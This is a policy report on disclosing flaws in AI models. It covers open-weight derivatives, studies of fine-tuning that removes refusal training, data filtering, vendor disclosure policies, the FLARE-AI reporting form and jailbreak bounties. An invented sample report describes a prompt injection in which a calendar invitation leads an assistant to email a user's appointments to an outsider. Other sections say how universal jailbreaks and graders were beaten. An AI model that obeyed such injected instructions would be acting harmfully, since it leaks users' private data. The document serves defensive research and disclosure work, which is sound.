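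Download counts overstate the number of users, especially for small models, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, as Hugging Face (2026) acknowledges. The number of derivatives better indicates how far a flaw could spread. In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, and people had been adding 180 to 210 a day, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba put the number at more than 300,000. Much of the difference may come from what each company counts as a derivative, since in March Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family but over 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen".

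A flaw in one Qwen model would affect only the derivatives of that model, and perhaps not all of them. Fine-tuning can change a behavior by accident, so a prompt that exploits the flaw in the original may fail on a derivative, or work better. Someone would have to test each derivative to find out, and nobody is likely to test them all.

Some derivatives exist because people want the safeguards gone. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 7.52 million downloads for the original Qwen3.8-27B and 1.73 million for one derivative advertised as uncensored. People who chose that derivative for its missing safeguards would not install a version that restored them.

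### How further training removes safeguards

The only safeguards that stay with the weights are those the developer trained into them, mainly refusal training, and they are fragile. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reviews research which found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can suppress a model's refusals, and that even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken them. Methods that need less computing power have made such changes easier. Many jailbreak reports therefore matter less for open weights, because someone who can remove the refusals altogether has little need for a prompt that gets around them.

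Researchers have tried to make refusal training withstand fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced one such defense, TAR, in 2024. The defender repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. If this works, a real attacker who starts from those weights should make little progress.

Papers on tamper-resistant defenses have often reported that the defenses withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (small adjustments of the weights). When other researchers attacked the defended models, even the best defenses lasted only several hundred steps, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. Tests by Qi and colleagues had already weakened the claims for TAR, one of these defenses, in 2024. The results probably differ because teams tend to test their own defenses against the attacks they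 designed them to resist.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering under the same conditions. Five of the models were hardened versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including the TAR version that its creators had released. For each pairing of model and attack, the team ran 40 trials with different settings, since a real attacker can also keep adjusting until something works. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. They excluded any attack that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. Otherwise, a model could look dangerous because it agreed to everything, even if the tampering had ruined its ability to help.

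Each of the 21 models, including the five hardened versions, scored above 0.74 after its worst attack. This is strong evidence that none of these defenses would stop a determined attacker. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic misuse, because an answer can be specific and convincing without being correct. The 21 models were also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), though the team also tested models with 32 and 70 billion. Retraining the largest open models takes far more hardware, but one person with that hardware can upload the retrained model for everyone else.

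### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training teaches a model not to use dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) concludes that filtering the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

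This protection should probably last longer. Fine-tuning can quickly bring back knowledge that a model has learned but was trained not to use. If the knowledge is missing, an attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more data and skill. But an attacker who already has a dangerous document may be able to paste it into the prompt and ask for help with it. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, since research on vaccines overlaps with research on biological weapons.

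In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot applied a similar idea to hacking in its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and simulated practice tasks but kept general coding skills (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts, using a test it had designed that involved exploiting real software vulnerabilities. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

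The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so other improvements in training far outweighed the filtering. Hacking is probably especially hard to filter because it relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Filtering may work better where the danger comes from specific facts, such as how to handle a particular pathogen.

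Moonshot had set itself the limited goal of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It seems to have met that goal on this test, since it recorded 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek. But neither of the scores for K3.1 Pro measures how cheaply someone could train the missing skill back in, which matters at least as much for open weights as the score at release.

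### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that cannot make safeguards last can still test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, by fine-tuning them as an attacker might. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of the practical knowledge and troubleshooting involved in dangerous biological work, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Two open models from other developers, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed about as well.

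OpenAI can monitor and restrict its closed model, so the small gap between that model and gpt-oss is not reassuring by itself. The better argument for release is that equally capable weights were already public and nobody could recall them. But each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged, a weakness this argument shares with the capability-gain axis of the CJS scale.

A worst-case test also covers only the attacks that the developer thinks of and has the resources to try. The weights remain available to people who may invent better attacks years later. The test is still worth running because the developer gets the result while it can cancel the release.

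### Who would want the fix

Reporting a flaw in open weights helps most when the person running the model wants to fix it. With a jailbreak, that person is often the attacker, who will ignore any correction. A prompt injection harms the deployer and its users, so they have every reason to act. Deployers usually also want to remove a backdoor planted in the weights, and an employer will usually want to fix a hiring model that marks down one ethnic group, at least if it knows about the problem and worries about lawsuits.

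A deployer can replace the model with a corrected version, put a filter in front of it, or take away its access to email and other tools. A vulnerability report has to reach deployers, and to be useful to them, it should identify the exact version of the model and include a safe test that they can run on their own derivatives.

Some flaws are in the software that loads the weights, and these can be patched in the usual way. For example, certain older file formats let someone hide commands in a model file that run when a program opens it. The loading software has maintainers and numbered versions, so coordinated disclosure works much as it does for any other program. A patched loader can reject every file that uses the trick, including files nobody has reported, but it cannot remove anything the model has learned.

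The developer can also correct the flaw in its next release. This may help more people than the number of old copies suggests, because interest in an open model fades quickly. Hugging Face reports that engagement usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. The 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of downloads. Warnings on those models' pages could therefore reach a large share of the people about to download a model, but not people who already have one.

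Finding affected derivatives is harder. Developers can embed fingerprints, signals that let people trace a derivative to its source, but these are less durable in open weights than in hosted models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also suggests that developers monitor publicly hosted derivatives, look for patterns of misuse on comparable hosted systems, and share early warnings. These measures would miss a private copy on someone's laptop. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for people who run disclosure programs, argues that guidance on accepting reports must now account for fine-tuned models that no developer controls.

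### The advantages of a copy that stays the same

Because released weights do not change, a report of a flaw in them is also easier to check than one about a hosted model, which may change before anyone checks the report. The finder can name the exact file, and other people can repeat the test years later without the developer's permission.

When US and British government institutes evaluated the open model Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks, according to NIST. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Moonshot, its developer, could not change the copies that other people had downloaded. Few people could repeat this evaluation on their own machines, because Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.5 terabytes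 even if each were compressed to four bits.

Outsiders can repair an open model as well as study it. Access to the weights let researchers outside Meta build hardened versions of Llama 3, and let other teams discover that the hardening failed. A hospital that finds a flaw in an open model can retrain its own copy without waiting for the developer. It can also keep using a version it has tested carefully, whereas the developer of a hosted model may retire a version at any time.

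Moonshot argues that open weights improve security because they help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also describes clear benefits of open-weight development, and notes that it is unclear how much risk these models add beyond that of closed ones. Hossain and colleagues measured how easily people can remove safeguards, not how much harm follows, so their work does not resolve that question. Still, the advantages of open weights for disclosure depend on people who want a safer model, and they do not restrain someone who wants to misuse an old copy.

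### A disclosure window without a fix

If nobody can fix the copies already in circulation, a disclosure window is useful only for what else people do during it. The developer can confirm the report, warn the deployers it knows about, prepare a filter, and check any models it has not yet released. Maintainers of loading software can write a patch if the flaw is in their code. The finder may also need time to warn other developers, in case the attack works on their hosted models. After that, there is little reason to keep the flaw secret from everyone else.

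Waiting also has a drawback, because more people adopt the model in the meantime. At the rate that Hugging Face recorded, people would create between 16,200 and 18,900 new Qwen derivatives during a 90-day embargo. Not all of them would inherit a given flaw, but their makers would have had no warning. Interest in a model usually lasts six weeks, so if a finder reported a flaw on the day of release, that period would end well before the embargo did, and slightly before even CERT/CC's 45-day deadline.

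A short disclosure window makes sense for a prompt injection because deployers can add a filter or remove tools before the attack becomes widely known. It makes much less sense for a jailbreak that works only on one open model. Anyone with a copy can train away the model's refusals, so keeping the prompt secret would protect very little.

Memorized personal data needs different treatment. Anyone with a copy of the weights can search them for this data indefinitely, and the people it describes cannot remove it. Publishing a prompt that produces someone's home address would harm that person, however long the finder waited. The finder can promptly warn the public that the model reproduces private information while permanently withholding the examples.

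A disclosure window is most useful before the weights are public. If a developer gives outside testers a few weeks with the finished model, it can still respond to their reports by retraining the model, removing data or deciding not to release it. After release, the same reports could lead to a better model, but the flawed one would remain available.

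## Where can a flaw be reported, and what will developers accept?

The disclosure period starts only when the finder reports the flaw to someone who can act on it. Many companies that sell AI products don't publish a contact for such reports, and those that do often exclude the kind of flaw the finder has found.

### The policies of 264 AI vendors

The broadest evidence comes from Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, who studied 264 vendors from product lists in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm. For each vendor, they searched bug bounty platforms, looked for the standard file in which many websites publish a security contact, searched the open web, and then checked the company's own site.

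They found no channel, not even an email address, for 96 vendors, or 36%. They may have missed a few channels, but a finder would probably miss those too. Another 21 vendors gave only a contact address. About 16% had a vulnerability disclosure program, and 40% ran a bug bounty. Only 8% of the companies that develop the underlying models had no channel, compared with 68% of the companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

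Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The team split what these policies said about AI into 422 passages and labeled each by theme. Two researchers first labeled the same 100 passages independently and agreed closely, and one of them then labeled the rest. The team also counted how often the policies accepted or refused each kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times refused |
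|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Percentages based on such small counts can mislead. The acceptance rate for jailbreaks is 27%, or 3 mentions out of 11, and it would rise to 45% if two of the other vendors started accepting them. For hallucinations, the study reports 17% in one place and 14% in another. The counts support 14%, which is one policy out of seven.

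The counts also leave out the 216 vendors that never mention AI flaws, some of which accept them anyway. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did not mention AI in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code.

Overall, vendors nearly always accept reports of flaws that expose customers' data or their own property, but are much less willing to accept reports of flaws that mainly harm outsiders. Google, for example, said it accepted reports of model extraction because models often contain sensitive intellectual property. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents involving these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the 41%, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

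The study's history of these policies is less reliable. It lists Asana, which makes project management software, as accepting reports of "prompt injection" in 2020. That date is probably wrong, because Willison coined the term in 2022. The study's account of current policies is also becoming outdated, since it ends in August 2025.

### Reasons for refusing jailbreak reports

Piao and colleagues found that the most common reason vendors gave for excluding an AI flaw was that it had no demonstrated security impact. This reason appeared in eight policies. Amazon, for instance, saw "no clear application security impact" in problems such as hallucinations. Four vendors, including GitHub, considered the risk low enough to accept. Others objected that the model was behaving as expected or that nobody could reliably reproduce the problem.

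OpenAI excludes model safety issues from its bounty because it can't fix them one by one. In a 2024 version of its Bugcrowd rules, it still asked people to submit them through a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model. Piao and colleagues counted eight vendors with a similar separate channel, including Dropbox, Cohere and GitHub. None of the eight paid for reports sent that way.

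These are reasonable grounds for not paying for every jailbreak, but they don't justify having no monitored inbox for reports. OpenAI's form shows that a developer can learn from a report without paying for it.

### What the main programs accept

OpenAI has separate programs for different flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent (a model that can act through tools such as a browser) if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may consider a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology into an ongoing one, open to approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement. Pogorelec (2026) reported a further change on November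 3: OpenAI raised its top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses.

Anthropic has had at least five routes for reporting jailbreaks alone. The rules of its public bug bounty, updated on May 7, 2026, exclude jailbreaks from rewards but give an email address for reporting them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has an open form, but only for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. People who find the same kind of jailbreak can earn money through the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* if Anthropic accepts their application and they agree to confidentiality. Since July, Anthropic has also taken reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through the bounty platform HackerOne.

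Anthropic (2026) closed an earlier disclosure program on the day it updated its bounty rules, and sent people to the bounty instead. A finder using an old bookmark could easily try to report to the closed program.

In January 2026, Anthropic had an open online form for reporting biology jailbreaks that did not require an application. This is an exception to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that anyone outside a bounty program has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But they are right that having somewhere to report is not enough. In their experience, getting a finding to the right team took personal contacts, which most finders don't have. They praise the Fable 5 program, which anyone can use without a confidentiality agreement, and would like Anthropic to do the same for other dangerous subjects.

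Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Google relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could mark an answer as "Offensive/Unsafe" or report it as unlawful, but they had nowhere to describe the method behind it and no assurance that anyone would act. Google does accept other attacks on its models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that its program defines four categories of prompt attack and excludes only the one for content violations.

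Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug bounty for generative AI, accepts reports about any company's models and coordinates with the affected developers. While Fable 5 was offline in June, 0DIN announced that it already had eleven jailbreaks for the model.

| Organization | Jailbreaks | Other flaws | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Universal biology jailbreaks, by application; a general form for harmful content | Agent hijacking that works at least 50% of the time; leaks of proprietary information | Own pages, March and July 2026; form, January 2026 |
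| Anthropic | By email; open form for biology; HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5; paid biology program by application | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Own pages: form, January 2026; bounties, May 2026; Fable 5 program, July 2026 |
| Google | Excluded; feedback buttons only | Three of four categories of prompt attack | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026; Longpre and colleagues, January 2026 |
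| Microsoft | Unclear | Several AI flaws, with a separate severity table | Piao and colleagues, August 2025 |
| Meta | Excluded | Conventional security flaws, such as access to other users' accounts | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Excluded from the bounty; email address for "model issues" | Conventional security flaws | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |
| 0DIN | Accepted for any developer's models | Other vulnerabilities in generative AI | Own page, June 2026; Longpre and colleagues, August 2025 |

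The entries for Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI are secondhand, and Microsoft's is more than a year old. Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the Edinburgh study, so its entry is the most likely to be out of date.

### An unanswered report to xAI

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety email address that xAI's bounty program gave for model issues, and received only an automated reply. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of the chemical weapon instructions.

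This is one finder's account of one report. Someone at xAI may have read it, or acted on it, without answering. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the flaw has been fixed, so they can't judge whether it is safe to publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that such silence sometimes has a legal motive. If a developer records that its model can help build a weapon and someone later uses it that way, the victims' lawyers could use the record to show that the developer knew of the danger. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer might prefer not to acknowledge the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI, as a sign that developers worry about liability. OpenAI retreated from that position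 after public criticism, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start.

The incentive is plausible, but there is little evidence that it explains why any particular developer didn't reply. Supporting a liability bill shows that a company fears lawsuits, but doesn't show that it ignores reports. OpenAI and Anthropic face similar legal risks and still invite some jailbreak reports. Staying silent also may not protect a developer much, because the finder keeps a copy of the report and an automated reply is some evidence that it arrived. Having too few staff to handle reports would explain what happened to Barton-Cooper just as well.

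### From a report template to FLARE-AI

In *Position*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed three changes to how AI flaws are reported. The 34 contributors, from fields including software security, machine learning and law, wanted a standard report template and rules of conduct for people who look for flaws. They also wanted developers to replace disclosure programs that cover only conventional security bugs with broader ones that give researchers legal protection. Finally, they proposed shared infrastructure to distribute each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

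FLARE-AI is an attempt to build much of this. It is an open-source reporting form, and its designers began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems, run by developers, security agencies and databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Longpre and colleagues identified five problems:

- **Finding a channel.** Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.
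- **Unclear scope.** Some systems accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and they classify harms in incompatible ways.
- **Too much or too little information.** One OpenAI form has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Most systems collect only the name of the model, although developers also need to know the version and how the finder reached it.
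- **Little sharing.** Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so a finder whose attack works on several models has to fill in several forms.
- **Illegal material.** Few systems warn finders that merely possessing or sending some evidence, above all child sexual abuse material, may be a crime.

The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the normal process stops and the finder gets directions to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which of four types the report is: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. For example, a jailbreak that nobody has misused yet is a vulnerability, and a chatbot's tendency to give bad medical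 advice is a hazard if it hasn't hurt anyone.

This sorting determines which further questions appear. A finder can fill in as many as 30 fields, but only six are compulsory, because the security researchers consulted feared that a long form would put people off. The software then suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw. The finder can send the report to any of them at once, or download it and send it privately. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that someone could steal.

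Even three simple questions can produce a doubtful answer. Longpre and colleagues answer yes to the question about harm in their sample report on the partial extraction of OpenAI's models. But the researchers who carried out that attack had OpenAI's permission and deleted what they took. Staff who relied on the answer would treat a controlled experiment as an incident with victims.

Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found before, and the designers fixed the confusing terms and missing options that came up. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. CERT/CC, MITRE and several developers helped with the design, and some organizations have committed to receiving reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a concrete first step that depends on developers choosing to engage. They would go further and set up a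 central clearinghouse. FLARE-AI would have let Barton-Cooper notify several developers at once in October 2025, but it would not have obliged xAI to answer him.

### A report that a developer can reproduce

The following report and the assistant it describes, Larkspur 3, are invented. The report includes the kinds of information that FLARE-AI collects, plus a count of attempts.

| Field | Entry |
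|---|---|
| System | Larkspur 3, version of September 14, 2026, used through its website with calendar and email access switched on |
| Time and place | October 5, 2026, 14:00 to 17:30 UTC, from Ireland; session identifiers attached |
| Type | No known harm; an attacker could use it; no illegal material. Vulnerability |
| Expected behavior | The assistant summarizes a calendar invitation and ignores any instructions inside it |
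| Observed behavior | The assistant emailed the user's appointments to an address given in the invitation, without asking |
| Steps | Send the attached invitation from one test account to another, ask the assistant about the day's schedule, then check the outgoing mail |
| Frequency | 46 of 200 attempts, each in a new conversation; 0 of 200 with the instructions removed from the invitation |
| Evidence | The invitation and a log of all 400 attempts, including the failures |
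| People at risk | Anyone whose assistant reads invitations from strangers |
| Other systems | None tested |
| Disclosure | Nobody else informed; publication planned for January 3, 2027, after 90 days |

The session identifiers let the developer's staff find the conversations in their logs, even if the model has changed since. The location may matter because different laws can apply. The second set of 200 attempts shows that the hidden instructions caused the leak, rather than a general tendency of the assistant to forward appointments. Both test accounts belonged to the finder, so no real user's appointments leaked.

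Developers' instructions often leave out the details that matter most when the flaw is in a model. Anthropic lists eight things a vulnerability report should contain, including the steps to reproduce the problem and the web address where it occurs. The list suits a flaw in a website, but it does not mention the model's version or the number of attempts. For jailbreaks, the company asks only for enough detail to replicate the issue.

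Even this careful report could be rejected. The attack on Larkspur works 23% of the time, and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a 50% success rate for this kind of flaw. But an attacker can send the same invitation to many people. If each attempt is independent, sending it to ten gives about a 93% chance that at least one assistant will leak its user's appointments. OpenAI presumably wants to exclude flukes, but requiring a minimum number of attempts and a comparison without the hidden instructions would do that just as well, without excluding attacks like this one.

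## What have bug bounties for jailbreaks paid for and found?

A developer could confirm the Larkspur report by checking a test account's outgoing mail. Most software bounties pay for flaws like that, which staff can reproduce and fix. Jailbreaks are harder to pay for, because a persistent user can get almost any chatbot to write something it should have refused. Many early bounties excluded them for that reason, as Anthropic's Michael Sellitto explained in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released (Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*).

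### Forbidden questions and a grader

In a typical jailbreak bounty, the developer writes five to ten harmful questions, usually about biological or chemical weapons, and pays most for a single technique that gets the model to answer all of them. This is because, as *Constitutional Classifiers* explains, an amateur who wants to build a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a technique that works only occasionally is of limited use.

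Adding questions makes it much harder for a technique to count as universal. A technique with an independent 80% chance of success on each question would succeed on all of them about 33% of the time with five questions and about 11% of the time with ten. Real questions also differ in difficulty. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, more than 30 reports included a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four included one to the hardest. One well-guarded question can therefore keep an otherwise dangerous technique from counting as universal.

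Someone then has to judge the answers, and few people are qualified to check instructions for a weapon. Anthropic chose questions whose answers would not themselves be hazardous and left most of the grading to language models. A model without safeguards answered each question, and another model turned those answers into a checklist. A participant's answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the average answer from the model without safeguards.

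Participants learned to exploit the checklist. In some of the highest-scoring reports, they had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless. In others, they relied on very long answers that earned points through volume. Anthropic's researchers concluded that participants had mostly beaten the grader rather than the classifiers. This reflects well on the classifiers, but it also means a passing score is weak evidence of real danger.

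### Anthropic's bounties from 2024 to 2026

For the 2024 bounty, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them actively participated over two months. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports got passing answers to all ten questions, but nine got them for more than six. One report seemed to succeed completely, but its author had benefited from an error in the surrounding software that Anthropic would have had to fix however good its classifiers were. The software kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it.

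The system in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Such a high refusal rate also makes a jailbreak much harder to find.

Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. This is a fair criticism of the headline result, but the bounty also rewarded partial success. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for surveys about participants' hours.

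In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public jailbreaking challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline. It had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 so that all four received a prize.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses it found.

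Later bounties tested successive versions of the classifiers. In May 2025, Anthropic invited researchers to attack an unreleased version on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). This was probably the older system on which Cunningham and colleagues report four universal jailbreaks. For the last two versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, added a bonus for especially detailed answers, and cut the rewards for techniques that got fewer questions answered.

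| Anthropic's test | Effort | Top reward | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | About 4,720 hours | $15,000 | None |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours, 339 participants | $20,000 | One, plus one borderline |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 queries | At least $25,000 | Four, after 27 hours each on average |
| Classifier that reads both together | 226,000 queries | At least $25,000 | One, after 100 hours |
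| First two-stage version | 569,000 queries | $35,000 | None in the bounty; outside experts found some |
| Final version | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | $35,000 | None |

Before Fable 5's release in June 2026, more than 1,000 hours of testing, including an external bounty, found no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Quartz reported that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside organizations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and also found none.

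A researcher soon claimed to have broken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, public information. On June 30, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. But Amazon's technique, which led to the model's suspension, was narrow, and a bounty for universal jailbreaks would not have been designed to find it.

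### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has used a similar design but disclosed much less about its findings. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted researchers to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could carry out tasks on its own. The first person to get answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions with one prompt would win $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would win $10,000.

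In September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same prizes but required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and let participants attack the model only through Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. The shorter list made it easier to win, so it would be somewhat more reassuring if participants found nothing.

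When OpenAI made the program permanent in July 2026, it added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. It did not say whether anyone had won the earlier prizes, how many people had taken part or how long they had spent. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted to attract better participants, or because people had succeeded and it wanted more reports. Without that information, outsiders cannot use these bounties as evidence about the models' safeguards.

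### What "no universal jailbreak found" can show

A test that finds no universal jailbreaks still puts an upper limit on how often participants are likely to find them. If participants find them at a steady average rate, finding none in *T* hours gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/*T*. That limit is about one per 580 hours for the 1,736 hours spent on Anthropic's final system, and about one per 330 hours for 1,000 hours of testing.

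These limits are not very strict. Participants in the 2025 challenge found one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 would have had about a 76% chance of finding none. Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have been no stronger than the ones that failed in 2025. However, other evidence, such as the lower rate of serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's later bounties, suggests that the safeguards had improved.

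The total also doesn't show how long each person kept trying. The 183 active participants in 2024 spent about 26 hours each on average, and the 339 in the public challenge spent about 11. The universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's older classifiers took 27 hours each on average, and the one for the next version took 100. A thousand people who each give up after 10 hours may never find a jailbreak that one specialist would find in 100. Results would be much more informative if developers published how many participants spent at least 50 or 100 hours.

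Anthropic's first two-stage system withstood the bounty's participants but not the outside experts, which is the clearest warning from these programs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. They don't name the models, so we can conclude little about any particular developer, but some models have fallen to methods that take far less effort than those the bounties were built to reward.

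A null result is therefore best read as evidence that most people with skills and incentives similar to the participants' will not break the system in a few days. This is useful to know because many would-be attackers are less skilled than the participants. But it does not rule out that a well-funded group could succeed with months of work.

### Rewards for jailbreaks and for software bugs

OpenAI's increased rewards of November 2026 are for security vulnerabilities in the company's software, according to Pogorelec, and do not apply to jailbreaks. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. The widely reported maximum of $172,000 includes bonuses for good reports and loyal researchers.

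OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn, and generally excludes jailbreaks too. OpenAI has offered at most $50,000 for a jailbreak, in its biology program. That is half the highest base reward for a software bug.

Jailbreak bounties have been cheap for developers. Anthropic's 2024 payments come to about $20 per estimated hour of work, and those for the public challenge to about $15. Individual earnings must have varied widely, since participants were paid for results and many presumably earned nothing. A professional security firm would charge far more per hour, but its fee would also cover careful work that found no jailbreak.

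### Anthropic's closed and open programs

The confidentiality agreement for Anthropic's biology program lets participants say that the program exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to discuss any jailbreak they find ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, the classifiers, the models or the other participants. But Anthropic may use, store and publish participants' data indefinitely. OpenAI's 2025 bounties had similar terms, which covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

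Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which opened in July 2026, has almost the opposite rules:

| | Biology program | Cyber program for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Anyone, with no agreement |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | After agreeing on the timing with Anthropic |
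| Telling other developers | No clear permission | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risks does. The cyber program opened just after the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, when Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle reports. The timing supports their explanation, but the two fields also differ. Security researchers have long expected to publish their findings, and would probably have objected to a program that didn't let them. A biology jailbreak could also help cause harm that a software update could not undo.

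Anthropic already used fairly open terms for ordinary software bugs. In its public bounty rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organizations. But researchers must wait for written confirmation before disclosing anything about the original bug, and the rules set no deadline for giving it, so the company controls when they can disclose.

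### The dispute over confidentiality

Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, since anyone who sees the prompt may be able to use it. It can also be useful after a repair. Peng and colleagues found that retrained classifiers are weaker against modified attacks, so an attacker who reads about a blocked jailbreak may be able to build a new one from it. If the test questions leaked, the bounty would also be a worse test, because participants could tailor their techniques to them.

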